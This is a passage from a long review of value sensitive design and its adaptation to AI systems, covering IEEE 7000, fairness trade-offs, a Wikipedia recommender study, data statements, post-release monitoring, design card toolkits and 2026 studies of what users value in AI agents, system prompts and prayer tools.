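Value-based engineering also differs from VSD in that the standard's process has every team apply several moral theories, whereas VSD leaves the choice of theory to each project. Kathrin Bednar and Spiekermann support this approach in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, concluding that different ethical theories open up different perspectives on the same technology. Using several theories partly answers the critics who want VSD to commit to a theory. But theories that help a team notice more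 values can still disagree about which values matter most, and the team still has to rank those values.

The method also advises against relying on generic lists of values, such as the VSD founders' list of 13. It requires executives to endorse the chosen values personally and to be willing to abandon an investment if they cannot resolve its ethical problems. VSD, by contrast, mainly addresses designers, who seldom have the power to cancel a product. The organisation also keeps a register of values and shares both the register and a statement of its ethical policy, so outsiders can compare them with the product.

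Public information about the standard's use is mostly announcements and individual cases. In October 2024 the City of Vienna said it would use value-based engineering to improve its online portal for citizens, aiming for at least one certification. A training company has applied the method to the introduction of new business software, and a European research project has used it to assess the ethics of cultured meat and seafood. A European Defence Agency white paper recommends it for the design of all systems. Since July 2024, Austrian Standards has offered certificates to individuals who can show that they know the process.

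Other companies may use the standard without saying so. The known cases show that organisations outside universities will adopt a demanding procedure, but none includes a comparison with similar products made without it. A certificate for following a process also does not prove that the values were ranked soundly.

### How an outsider can check a product

Buyers, staff representatives and journalists rarely see the meetings in which a team discusses values. But they can pick one value from the company's publicity and ask for a norm, a requirement and a test result that correspond to it. If the company can produce only a policy document, the value may never have reached the engineers. Outsiders can also ask what an inconvenient restriction in the product is for, since a restriction that nobody can explain is easy to remove in the next release.

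Default settings matter because many people never change them. A tester can set up the invented assistant, leave the defaults in place, and see whom it records and who receives the summary. The tester should then act as someone without an account, such as a customer discussed in a meeting, and try to find out what the assistant has stored and how to correct it.

It is a warning sign if outsiders cannot check a product. In 2007 a Dutch judge prohibited the voting computers then in use. Van de Poel lists two faults: the machines did not guarantee a secret vote, and nobody could check the count independently. Voters therefore had to take even a correct count on trust.

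If a value made a difference, the company has usually given up something for it, such as a profitable feature or a group of customers, or accepted a few weeks' delay. An outsider can ask what the team dropped or changed and look for the result in the product. If the makers of the assistant say they put candour first but still sell managers a score for speaking time, the product is better evidence of their priorities than the statement.

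The last check is whether anyone measures the effect after release. Van de Poel recommends testing a prototype in both intended and unexpected ways, then monitoring the finished product, because people's behaviour can cancel out a benefit. More efficient light bulbs saved less energy than their designers expected because people installed more lamps. For the assistant, a report that 98 per cent of employees pressed "agree" would be less informative than asking those employees six months later, with no manager in the room, whether they had felt able to refuse.

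## Adapting the method to AI systems

An engineer can write a rule that makes a server delete recordings within 24 hours. With machine learning, engineers write much less of a product's behaviour themselves. They choose a model, some data and a goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well on the data. For example, the invented meeting assistant learns how a Glaswegian pronounces "Thursday", well or badly, from recordings of other people rather than from a rule an engineer wrote.

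The assistant's restriction on who can open a transcript is ordinary code, and the usual methods work for it. Its speech recognition and summarising are learned, which makes several steps of VSD harder.

### What machine learning changes

The first difficulty is turning values into requirements. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to flag tax returns that may be fraudulent. The designers want to avoid bias, so they remove ethnicity from the data. The network can still use postcodes, which often reveal ethnicity, so they remove those too. But if the network learns from civil servants' past decisions, it may copy their prejudices. If it learns instead from which investigations uncovered fraud, it may develop a biased rule that nobody wrote or expected.

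The designers could also train the network to be both fair and effective, but they would first have to define fairness. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* recounts a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its defenders said it was about equally accurate for defendants of every ethnicity. Journalists at ProPublica replied that the software could not be fair if it made serious errors, such as false alarms, more often for one ethnicity than for another.

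Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that in each of two districts, the tax office's network finds 80 per cent of the fraud, and half of the returns it flags are fraudulent.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent returns | 100 | 200 |
| Fraudulent returns flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Honest returns flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of honest returns flagged | 8.9% (80 of 900) | 20% (160 of 800) |

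A flag is equally reliable in both districts, yet an honest taxpayer in District B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. In general, the share of honest returns that the network flags is s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v, where s is the share of fraud it finds, p is the share of returns that are fraudulent, and v is the share of flags that are correct. If p differs between districts while s and v do not, the share of honest returns flagged must differ too, unless every flag is correct. "Freedom from bias" therefore leads to at least two requirements that the office usually cannot meet together, and the office has to choose between them on moral grounds.

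Learning from data also adds stakeholders. They include people whose voices helped train the assistant, even if they never attend a meeting where it is running, and people who are affected because the data lacked recordings of speech like theirs.

Testing becomes less conclusive because a learned system can change after release. Some systems keep learning from new data, while others stay the same until the developer retrains or replaces them. In either case, a summary feature that treated everyone's remarks evenly in March may not do so in June. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that a system may "disembody" the values its designers built into it.

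The reasons for a model's output can also be hard to inspect, which complicates both technical work and interviews. An employee whose remarks are repeatedly left out of summaries may want to know whether the cause is her voice, her subject or her habit of speaking last. If the engineers cannot tell her, she can object to the result but has little basis for suggesting a fix.

### Principles for AI and a longer process

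Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to VSD. They first add a set of principles for "AI for social good", which Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues had drawn up, to the middle level of the value hierarchy, where they serve as norms. In plain terms, the seven principles ask designers to:

- state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in small steps;
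- prevent people from manipulating the data on which its predictions depend;
- intervene in people's lives in ways that suit their circumstances and leave them options;
- explain the system in terms its audience can follow, and be open about its purpose;
- protect privacy and obtain consent for the use of personal data;
- remove irrelevant data that could lead to unfair results;
- avoid automating the way people make sense of things so far that it narrows or distorts meaning.

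The principle about irrelevant data leads the tax office to remove ethnicity and postcodes from its data. Releasing the network in small steps gives the office a chance to find a bias that emerges later. The principle about explanation may rule out some kinds of model.

The second change is to distinguish values that a design promotes, which are targets to meet as far as possible, from values that it respects, which are limits it may not cross. Designers should promote socially desirable ends, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They should respect four values that a European Union expert group set out for AI: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand the system and that someone is accountable for it.

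The makers of the invented assistant might promote the inclusion of deaf employees by making captions as accurate as they can, and respect privacy by never letting captions leave the meeting. Under this scheme, they could not justify sending captions to an outside company merely to improve accuracy. Limits can also conflict with each other. To check that the assistant is fair to people with different accents, the makers need to know who has which accent, and some employees may regard that information as private.

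The third change is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use. Umbrello and van de Poel divide the process into four phases, which a team repeats as necessary. Their example is Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, introduced in April 2020. They discuss it as a contact-tracing app, although its stated purpose was to collect data such as heart rate and sleep from volunteers and map possible infections by postcode.

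1. **Context.** The app was a response to a pandemic in which public health conflicted with economic stability. Tracing infections might allow people to resume travel and work with less risk.
2. **Values.** The app promotes the UN goal of good health and has to respect the four values for AI. Studying the context brings out further concerns. The app was voluntary, but employers or public transport companies might start to require something like it, and people might then turn off their phones to hide their contacts. In the Netherlands, 60 scientists and other experts warned that a tracing app could lead to discrimination, or make people feel so safe that they stopped keeping their distance.
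3. **Requirements.** Preventing harm leads to the norms of protecting privacy and avoiding unfair data. Possible technical requirements include replacing names with pseudonyms, storing data on the phone and deleting it automatically after a set time.
4. **Prototypes.** The developers should begin with very small trials and gradually enlarge them, as researchers do with new drugs. They should study people's behaviour as well as the software, since no inspection of the code could show whether users will keep their distance. If a trial reveals a new value or an unexpected harm, the team returns to an earlier phase.

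Umbrello and van de Poel applied their process to the app only on paper and after its release, when scholars had already warned publicly about compulsion and false security. The process gives a team a place to record such warnings, but the example cannot show that a team would have thought of them in time. The emergency also encouraged the institute to release the app directly, and the process gives no guidance on how much testing a government should give up when delay would lead to deaths.

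Umbrello and van de Poel explain more convincingly why both sets of values are necessary. A system can obey every limit and still do nobody any good, and a company can advertise its contribution to a UN goal while ignoring the limits. The goals are broad enough that the assistant's makers could probably claim to serve "decent work", so an outsider would learn more by checking whether the assistant obeys the limits.

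### Choosing an algorithm with the people it affects

Zhu, Yu and colleagues adapted value-sensitive design to algorithms and tried it on a live system (*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, 2018). They thought developers usually involved stakeholders too late, after choosing what an algorithm should predict and training it on past decisions. In their method, developers first study stakeholders' values, then build prototypes that reflect those values, agree with the community on how to test the prototypes, release and refine them, and evaluate the results.

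The researchers worked with WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a subject such as military history. The number of these groups had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The researchers wanted to build a tool to recommend new members to the groups.

Fifty-nine members of 17 projects answered a survey. Many organisers preferred to recruit editors with some experience, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners, who were leaving in large numbers. The organisers wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

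The researchers then applied a version of value dams and flows. They dropped fully automatic invitations because some people strongly objected. Where stakeholders merely had different preferences, the researchers built several versions instead of choosing one. They wrote four formulas for ranking candidates:

- the number of recent edits to articles within the project's subject;
- the similarity between the topics a candidate edited and the project's topics;
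- the number of messages a candidate had left on members' discussion pages;
- the overlap between the articles that a candidate and current members had edited.

The last formula takes the number of articles two people have both edited and divides it by the product of the square roots of their totals. If one has edited 25 articles and the other 100, with 10 in common, the score is 10/(5 × 10), or 0.2. The researchers ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, to stop experienced candidates from crowding out beginners.

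The researchers published their plan on Wikipedia's discussion pages, let organisers volunteer, and sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first batch, organisers complained that some candidates had been vandals, so the researchers filtered out anyone with a ban or warning. They also withdrew two formulas that had confused some organisers, and later restored one with a better explanation.

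Sixteen organisers actively used the tool, receiving 385 recommendations and sending 100 invitations. They invited 47 per cent of the people recommended by the simplest formula, which counted recent edits, compared with 16 to 28 per cent for the other formulas. Organisers invited beginners and experienced candidates at almost the same rate.

The researchers compared each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Editing fell by 62 per cent among suitable experienced candidates who received no message, but by only 19 per cent among those whom an organiser invited, and the invited editors did not edit less elsewhere on Wikipedia. Invited beginners did no better than beginners who received no message. The tool had not helped Wikipedia to keep its beginners, but the researchers would have concluded that it served both groups equally if they had looked only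 at invitation rates.

Even the result for experienced editors is uncertain. Organisers chose whom to invite, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. Zhu and colleagues also sent standard invitations to randomly chosen candidates, with no measurable effect. The personal messages may therefore have helped, or the organisers may have been good at judging who would stay.

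The case is good evidence that stakeholders can influence an algorithm's design while it is in use, but weaker evidence that they can do so with machine learning, because the researchers wrote all four formulas by hand and could change any of them in an afternoon. Organisers still found two of the formulas confusing, and a neural network would be much harder to explain to them. The researchers list explanation among the method's unsolved problems. They also did not know how to turn people's comments into changes to a complex model, or how to combine the wishes of very large groups.

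### Recording whose language a model learns from

Data statements apply to an earlier stage, when developers choose the data. A data statement describes who produced the language in a dataset and why the dataset's creators selected it, so that others can judge where software trained on it is likely to work. In Bender and Friedman's first version, a full statement had nine parts, including the variety of language and the demographics of the speakers, and a short summary could go into a research paper.

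If the company that supplied the invented assistant's speech recogniser had written one, the assistant's makers might have learned that most of the speakers were young Californians reading aloud. They would then have had a reason to test the product with a Glasgow sales team before selling it there.

Bender and Friedman started with a conceptual investigation of bias and tried the data statement format on two real datasets, one of tweets and one of video interviews. They also wrote value scenarios about the format's possible effects. In one, the research community made data statements compulsory too quickly, which excluded researchers who could not easily produce them. They therefore called for studies of how different people would use the format.

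*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes an online workshop held in May 2020 for 38 practitioners from 16 countries. They brought 29 datasets, including collections in Basque, Javanese and Yoruba, wrote data statements and commented on one another's. The researchers used the results to revise the data statement format, compared it with another documentation scheme to find remaining gaps, and published a second version with advice on writing. There is now a third version, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024).

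The format has thus been used and revised in practice, unlike most adaptations of VSD for AI. But the workshop tested how people write data statements, not whether reading one helps a company make a better decision about where to use its software. Nearly all the participants were researchers who create datasets, so the people whose language the datasets contained had little say. In *Language Dataset Documentation Design*, McMillan-Major (2023) treats learning from Deaf and Indigenous communities as a way to make such documentation more responsive to their needs.

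Detailed descriptions can also expose people. In a dataset of 12 speakers of a rare dialect, listing each speaker's age, sex and village may identify them. Text gathered from much of the web is hard to describe in this way because nobody knows who most of the writers were.

Other researchers have used VSD to design documentation for models as well as datasets. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes templates for Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and for GEM, a project that tests text-generating software. Work on the templates began with a stakeholder analysis. For *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), researchers watched practitioners at work to learn where existing documentation fell short. In all these projects, VSD helped to shape a document about an AI system, but the system itself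 can stay unchanged.

### Monitoring after release

Mark de Reuver and colleagues, including van Wynsberghe and van de Poel, argued in 2020 that better research before release cannot remove all uncertainty about digital platforms, because other people invent some uses only after release. They thought the same applied to machine learning. They therefore wanted teams to repeat VSD's three investigations throughout a product's life and add a fourth activity, reflexivity, in which a team asks whether it is still pursuing the right values.

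They used the taxi service Uber as an example. Uber hid a passenger's name and photograph from drivers until they had accepted a ride, which should have made discrimination harder. But researchers in Boston found that drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with names that sounded African American. A team that learned this could redesign the cancellation rules without changing its values. After reports of drivers assaulting women, however, the team would have to recognise a value it had not been designing for. Freedom from bias did not cover the assaults, since they would be no more acceptable if men suffered them equally often.

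De Reuver and colleagues also suggested "moral sandboxing", in which invited users try a product in a closed environment while designers watch for harmful uses. They applied these ideas to Uber only as a written example, and called for tests on other technologies, including AI.

Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, object that De Reuver and colleagues leave the reflection to the provider and offer little help when the provider does nothing. They discuss software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, partly using facts such as a criminal record or a past sexual assault. The software developed gradually from older record-keeping systems, so it had no clear first stage at which to build in values. If a doctor trusts a mistaken score over the patient's own account, the patient has no way to start a redesign.

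Pozzi and Tacq look instead to tools that outsiders can build. For example, Turkopticon adds workers' reviews to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, to help other workers decide which tasks to accept. This working tool gives workers some influence over a system they do not own. But it cannot give them a minimum wage, which would require action by the company or a government.

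Monitoring of the hypothetical meeting assistant would have to measure errors separately for different groups of speakers. Suppose that before an update, the software gets 6 per cent of words wrong for nine-tenths of the staff and 14 per cent wrong for the remaining tenth, whose accents it handles badly. After the update, the first figure falls to 4 per cent and the second rises to 20 per cent. The average error rate falls from 6.8 to 5.6 per cent, so someone who saw only the average would consider the update a success.

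The makers could catch this by testing every update, before release, on the same set of recordings from volunteers in each group. They would decide in advance how large a gap between groups blocks an update, and name the person who can withdraw an update. They would also need new recordings from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting a product to pass the same test may improve little beyond its results on that test.

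Such tests would miss a change in how employers use the product. If a firm started recording disciplinary hearings, the transcripts might be accurate, but an employee's job could depend on them. The makers would have to ask whether the assistant should be used in hearings at all. They are more likely to learn of the new use from a complaint than from a test, which is another reason to build in the feedback tools that Yetim wanted.

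### What happens when researchers apply VSD unchanged

Most of these proposals alter VSD, but Cociancig and Heuer wanted to know how its original form works for AI. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for abstracts containing "value sensitive design" and found 474 papers from 2000 to 2024. They excluded 155 papers whose researchers had not carried out any of the three investigations, and others that modified the method or did not deal with AI, which left 37.

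| Finding | Studies out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Included a conceptual investigation | 34 |
| Included all three kinds of investigation | 21 |
| Reported repeating a step | 1 |
| Addressed autonomy | 17 |
| Addressed privacy | 15 |
| Addressed universal usability | 0 |
| Mentioned generative AI | 1 |

Earlier reviews had found that technical work was neglected, but Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI because more than half the studies included such work. However, much of it consisted of translating values into requirements, and researchers seldom explained how they did this. For example, in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, Chen and Zhu (2018) analysed the stakeholders and values of an existing tool for studying how students learn. They found conflicts to consider in later versions, but conceded that matching many human values with many possible algorithms is difficult.

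Cociancig and Heuer's count of one repeated step may be too low, because they cite several studies in which researchers refined a prototype after getting feedback and don't explain why they left these out. They are also inconsistent about where the values came from. They report that, for most values, researchers drew on theory or earlier literature more often than on stakeholders, but later say that they found no significant general preference for either source.

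The absence of universal usability is surprising, since software that misunderstands some people's speech clearly fails to provide it. Some researchers may have treated such failures as fairness problems instead. The figure for generative AI is out of date because the search ended in January 2025, before most of the studies in which researchers ask users what they value in chatbots and agents.

Cociancig and Heuer also count a wide range of technology as AI. They looked for words such as "algorithm" and "model" in the text, and the 37 studies they reviewed include work on missiles and virtual reality. They found that researchers followed much the same procedure whatever the type of system, which suggests that the special difficulties of machine learning had little influence on how they applied the method.

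Their main recommendations are that researchers should:

- begin with a conceptual investigation, then repeat all three kinds;
- treat themselves as stakeholders and disclose their own values, perhaps after using the Envisioning Cards;
- use an established procedure to identify stakeholders, such as Yoo's peg dolls;
- develop lists of values for particular fields, such as health care or news;
- say which moral theory they rely on, if any;
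- check their translation of values by comparing similar systems or showing mock-ups to designers.

The first recommendation gives beginners a clear place to start, although the method's founders deliberately allow any starting point. The last is probably the most useful, because it gives other people something to criticise before engineers build the system. Cociancig and Heuer illustrate their advice by outlining two projects, a self-driving vehicle and a psychotherapy chatbot, but they carried out neither. Their review relies on one database and omits 16 papers they could not access and four in other languages.

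A 2023 review by Malak Sadek, Rafael Calvo and Céline Mougenot compared the instructions for seven AI design processes, including IEEE 7000, value-sensitive algorithm design, Umbrello and van de Poel's process, and those from Microsoft and PwC. It found that only IEEE 7000 and Microsoft's workbook gave enough practical guidance, while value-sensitive algorithm design and Umbrello and van de Poel's process were the only ones to include prototypes that let people check whether the design still reflected the intended values. A team that wanted both would have to combine two processes.

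Sadek's group criticised the processes for relying mainly on conceptual examples. The criticism is fair of Umbrello and van de Poel's work but overlooks the six months that Zhu's team spent on Wikipedia. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) later presented advice for the makers of such toolkits.

Some critics argue that VSD's list of 13 values cannot fit AI. Cociancig and Heuer describe it as a product of 1990s technology and cite Gerdes and Frandsen, who ask how values that change over time can align with systems that keep learning. Umbrello and van de Poel also consider the list insufficient, mainly because it lacks values such as explicability.

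The list has gaps, but a team can add explicability, as Umbrello and van de Poel do, or ask stakeholders what else is missing. Freedom from bias, which is central to the tax office's case, has been on the list since 2003. Continued learning is a bigger problem than the list's age because it affects any list, however recent. A system that supported a value at release may no longer do so a year later. The assistant's makers would need a budget to retest it and permission to withdraw an update that customers have already paid for.

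## Card toolkits and value studies for generative AI and agents

Retesting can show that an AI product no longer supports a value, but a conflict is easier to fix while the product is still a sketch. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues, at the University of Washington, made the AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit for that early stage. They argue that designers tend to put off considering ethics until a team has committed to a technical plan, partly because most guidance is outside the software they work in. Their toolkit runs in FigJam, an online whiteboard, and is free to use or print.

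### The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit

The toolkit has three parts:

- **AI Capability Library.** This describes eight things an AI system can do: act, compare, detect, discover, estimate, forecast, generate and identify. Each has two examples.
- **Value–Harm Cards.** Each of the 24 cards has a definition of a value, real examples and questions about the design. Fourteen cards are for values that a design can enable, and ten are for values that it should safeguard.
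- **Value–Tension Map.** This is an empty grid. Designers put one card on each axis and place their product ideas in the quadrants.

The two groups of cards follow Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between values a design promotes and values it respects. The researchers drew the values from VSD's standard list, classifications of harm and writing on AI ethics, then merged or dropped some after discussions with designers and other researchers. The safeguarding cards serve as the harm cards, but they name something to protect, such as human oversight, so designers have to work out the harm themselves.

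The makers of the invented meeting assistant might start with "generate", which covers its summaries, and plot autonomy against trustworthiness. If speakers can silently rewrite what the summary says they promised, they have plenty of autonomy, but their colleagues have little reason to trust the record. If nobody can change the summary, colleagues know that no one has tampered with it, but a misquoted speaker has no remedy. Letting speakers add corrections beside the original would do better on both axes. The grid doesn't supply this design, but an empty corner may prompt the team to look for one. The researchers acknowledge that two axes simplify a conflict and cannot measure it.

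With the Envisioning Cards, a team works out which values and stakeholders matter, whereas the newer toolkit supplies the values and focuses on conflicts between them for a particular AI capability. It also leaves a record on the whiteboard that the team can reopen later. But it has no procedure for interviewing the people affected, and its makers describe it as an aid to early design, not a substitute for VSD's full research. They also acknowledge that it does not cover training data, so a team could fill the whole grid without asking who is represented in the data the assistant learned from.

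One earlier card tool for AI, Microsoft's 2019 game Judgment Call, combines VSD with fiction to help product teams discuss a technology's benefits and harms. Another, Value Cards, is a 2021 classroom toolkit by Hong Shen and colleagues that helps students debate the social effects of machine learning.

### What designers did with the toolkit

Thirty designers who had recently worked on AI products rated an early version of the toolkit from 1 to 7 after only watching videos of it, so their ratings reflect first impressions. They gave it an average of 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six hesitated because they would have to leave their usual software for a separate website. Twenty-one questioned the sliders for scoring a concept on each value, and one of them asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers moved the toolkit to FigJam,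 removed the sliders and added the map.

Twelve designers then used the new version in sessions of about 90 minutes. Each worked on one of two briefs, an AI product to support students' well-being or one to help city residents feel that they belong. One designer had planned a feature that detects stress and automatically suggests a break, but restructured the concept after placing the autonomy card beside the creativity support card and deciding that the feature took away the student's choice. Another had designed a personalised news feed for each resident, then wondered whether neighbours who were shown different versions of their neighbourhood were really living together. This designer kept the personal feeds and added a shared feed that no algorithm curates.

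Eleven of the 12 designers came up with specific features for their values only after using the cards. For example, one who wanted the product to be trustworthy added audit trails and user controls. A concept session should produce design changes like these. But the study had no group working without the toolkit, and the briefs already mentioned values such as autonomy and harms such as "toxic productivity", so some designers might have made the same changes after thinking about the brief for another half-hour.

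Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who used harm cards in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who first used them later, an average of 3.26 against 1.84. The designers could use the cards in any order, so those who turned to harms early may have been more willing to revise anyway, and they had more time left to do so. The averages also need explaining, because neither is possible if 12 people were split into two groups and each made a whole number of revisions.

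All the participants were designers. The researchers had set aside time for reflection, and they warn that teams with tight deadlines may find the same interruptions a burden.

### Designing AI with the help of AI

Designers increasingly develop their ideas with chatbots, which can influence the values in a concept. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, asked 18 designers to imagine an AI product that would support designers three years from now. Each chose one value from a list of ten and had 20 minutes to sketch a concept using tools such as ChatGPT. A 45-minute interview followed.

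Most designers chose efficiency, which is not among the VSD founders' 13 values. The researchers had added it to their list, along with creativity and growth. They think designers chose it because the AI tools they use every day are also geared towards efficiency. The assignment is a simpler explanation, since designers who have to invent something to support them in their work will naturally think of saving time.

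Sixteen of the 18 designers struggled to turn their value into concrete ideas, and 13 accepted the chatbot's suggestions too early. One recalled that the suggestions sounded technically solid and matched the chosen value, which gave a false sense of having explored the alternatives. Many of the efficiency concepts were similar, with automated workflows and ranked task lists. A concept based on autonomy would automatically check whether design elements met an organisation's standards, but the sketch showed no way for a person to overrule the result.

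The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like. One felt that the chatbot's suggestions gave users "the appearance of choice without real agency" but could not explain exactly why. This is a reason to include harms in a card deck, because a team that cannot define autonomy may still recognise a feature that takes it away.

The researchers point out that the exercise was not a VSD process. They had analysed stakeholders themselves to help draw up the list of values, but did not ask participants to do so. Each participant had only one value, and so could easily miss conflicts with other values. The study also had no comparison group that sketched without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much the chatbots narrowed the designs.

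### Scoring a design against 19 values

*Tech Footprint Toolkit* (Colombo, Zhu and Pietrzykowski, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, takes a more structured approach. Designers first look at cards with examples of harm in eight areas of life: body, mind, self-perception, behaviour, values and beliefs, relationships, cultural identity, and societal structures. They then rate their own product against 8 to 24 statements for each relevant area, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each statement connects the area to one of 19 values. For instance, a statement connecting the body to identity is about whether the system supports people's ability to express their identity through their body. The toolkit averages the scores, draws them as a "footprint" on a chart, and ends with questions about how to reduce the harms.

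Linking a value to a part of someone's life and a possible change is useful, because "autonomy" is easier to discuss when a team has to say what a product does to people's relationships. The averages are less useful. If the makers of the invented assistant gave it a 4 on nine statements about relationships and a 1 on the statement about trust between colleagues, the average would be 3.7, which is on the positive side of the chart even though the product might stop people from talking freely. Another weakness is that the designers rate their own product.

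Twelve scholars assessed an early version of the toolkit, two groups of design students tried it in workshops, and four academics with experience of health technology discussed a digital prototype. One of the four expected the toolkit to determine a product's impact and was surprised that users had to estimate it themselves. Another objected that informed consent is a norm, not a value. The academics also found the list restrictive, and one asked whether people could add something they considered important.

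Colombo and colleagues responded by adding a statement to the online version on how they had selected the values, and they are considering letting teams add their own definitions. They also plan to look for alternatives to numerical scores, which the makers of the FigJam toolkit had already abandoned. The Delft list includes 11 of the founders' 13 values but omits property and environmental sustainability, so a team could complete the exercise for an energy-intensive AI product without considering its electricity use. The researchers plan to extend the toolkit to cover environmental effects.

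### What people value in an AI agent

The toolkits rely on designers to judge what matters. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) instead examines what users wrote about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Ma, Yang and colleagues selected 73,093 first-person accounts from about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between January and April 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label each account with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the agent had supported the value.

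The researchers started with the founders' list, left out courtesy, and added nine values after reading 50 posts. Autonomy was the most common value, narrowly ahead of dependability, each with about 20 per cent of the posts. Affordability came third with 14 per cent, followed by resource stewardship with 9 per cent and universal usability with 8 per cent. Universal usability appeared in none of the 37 AI projects that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, but about 6,000 of these posts concerned it, many of them about how hard the agent was to install.

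Ma's team arranged the 21 values in six groups, and the agent did much better on some than on others.

| Group of values | What it covers | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's goals and well-being while the agent acts | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Money and other resources | 47.9% |
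| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% |

People were often pleased with the agent's results but unhappy with the effort and expense of running it. The value was met in 67.7 per cent of the posts about whether a task succeeded, but in only 29.4 per cent of those about the work of supervising the agent. One user found that the agent was checking its schedule 48 times a day on an expensive model. Another complained that it kept asking permission to do things they had already requested.

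Ma and colleagues conclude that values in delegated work depend heavily on the limits set on the agent, such as what it may spend, what it may access and when it must ask. They recommend a hard spending limit, narrow access by default, approvals that last, and a test of completion that the user writes in advance. If the makers of the invented assistant let it email customers after meetings, they could have the employer decide beforehand whom it may contact, so that no one would have to approve every message.

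The high score for autonomy needs careful interpretation because in VSD autonomy belongs to people, but some of the posts in that group praise the agent's ability to work alone. Someone who gives an agent a phone number and a debit card may gain free time but lose control over what happens during that time.

The data also have limits. The researchers counted posts, not people, so one enthusiast could appear many times, and early adopters who write on Reddit may differ from later users. Six people checked 400 of the model's labels, but they could see those labels while deciding, and the same posts had helped to refine the definitions. The posts come from people who used or tried to use OpenClaw, so the study leaves out indirect stakeholders unless a user mentions them. If the agent reads a user's email, for example, these include the friends and customers who wrote to that user.

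### What people value in a chatbot's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a chatbot before a conversation begins, usually without showing it to users. It can set the chatbot's tone, its role and the subjects it avoids. A company can change it by editing text, without retraining the model. In July 2025, for example, xAI repeatedly added and removed instructions on political neutrality for its chatbot Grok within a week.

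In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics and surveyed 109 people. Participants rated the importance of VSD's 13 values for system prompts in general, and almost 80 per cent called privacy extremely important. Freedom from bias and human welfare came next. Environmental sustainability and identity came last, but every value averaged more than 3 on a five-point scale. Such ratings are weak evidence of priorities, because people can call everything important without giving anything up.

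Participants also chose up to five values for particular topics. More than 80 per cent chose freedom from bias for instructions about the quality of responses. Courtesy and calmness were popular for communication style but not for most other topics. Ma's team had left courtesy out of the OpenClaw study because it concerns politeness between people, so a value that seems irrelevant to one AI product can matter in another. The summary table and the main text give different lists of the values that more than half the participants chose overall, and only privacy and freedom from bias appear in both.

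In the same survey, 89 per cent wanted to see at least some information about system prompts, if only in certain situations, and 79 per cent wanted some influence over them. Only 8 per cent wanted unrestricted editing, and some participants said they did not know enough to edit the prompts well. Neumann and colleagues gave participants space to explain their answers, but the ratings covered only the 13 values, which did not include dependability, a value almost as common as autonomy in the OpenClaw posts.

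### AI for prayer

For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight Korean Christians to keep diaries about their prayers for two weeks and interviewed them before and after. The researchers did not start from a list of values but identified four in the diaries and interviews: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. Serenity is close to calmness on the founders' list, but a team using only that list would probably not have thought of authenticity, which here means a genuine connection with the divine.

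The researchers then drew storyboards of four imaginary AI systems to help people pray and showed them to 21 Korean Christians. Authenticity was crucial to the participants, who often felt that the mere presence of AI reduced it, especially when the AI led too much. Kwon and colleagues therefore treat leaving AI out as a legitimate design choice. A team that began with a list of features might have refined the prayers the system wrote without learning that some people did not want AI involved.

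Participants also disagreed with each other. One thought that typing prayers into a system would encourage reflection, while another found it tedious. The study was small and covered one religion in one country. Participants responded to storyboards, and they might feel differently after using a working system for a month. The researchers meant the concepts to provoke discussion and did not intend to build them.

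### Fixed lists again

Critics of VSD object that a published list favours the values on it. The 2026 projects vary widely in how far they avoid this.

| Project | Where the values came from |
|---|---|
| AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit | VSD's list and other literature, revised with designers |
| Designers using chatbots | Ten values supplied by the researchers |
| Tech Footprint Toolkit | 19 values from earlier literature |
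| OpenClaw posts | 12 values from VSD's list and nine added after reading posts |
| System prompts | VSD's 13 values |
| AI for prayer | Diaries and interviews |

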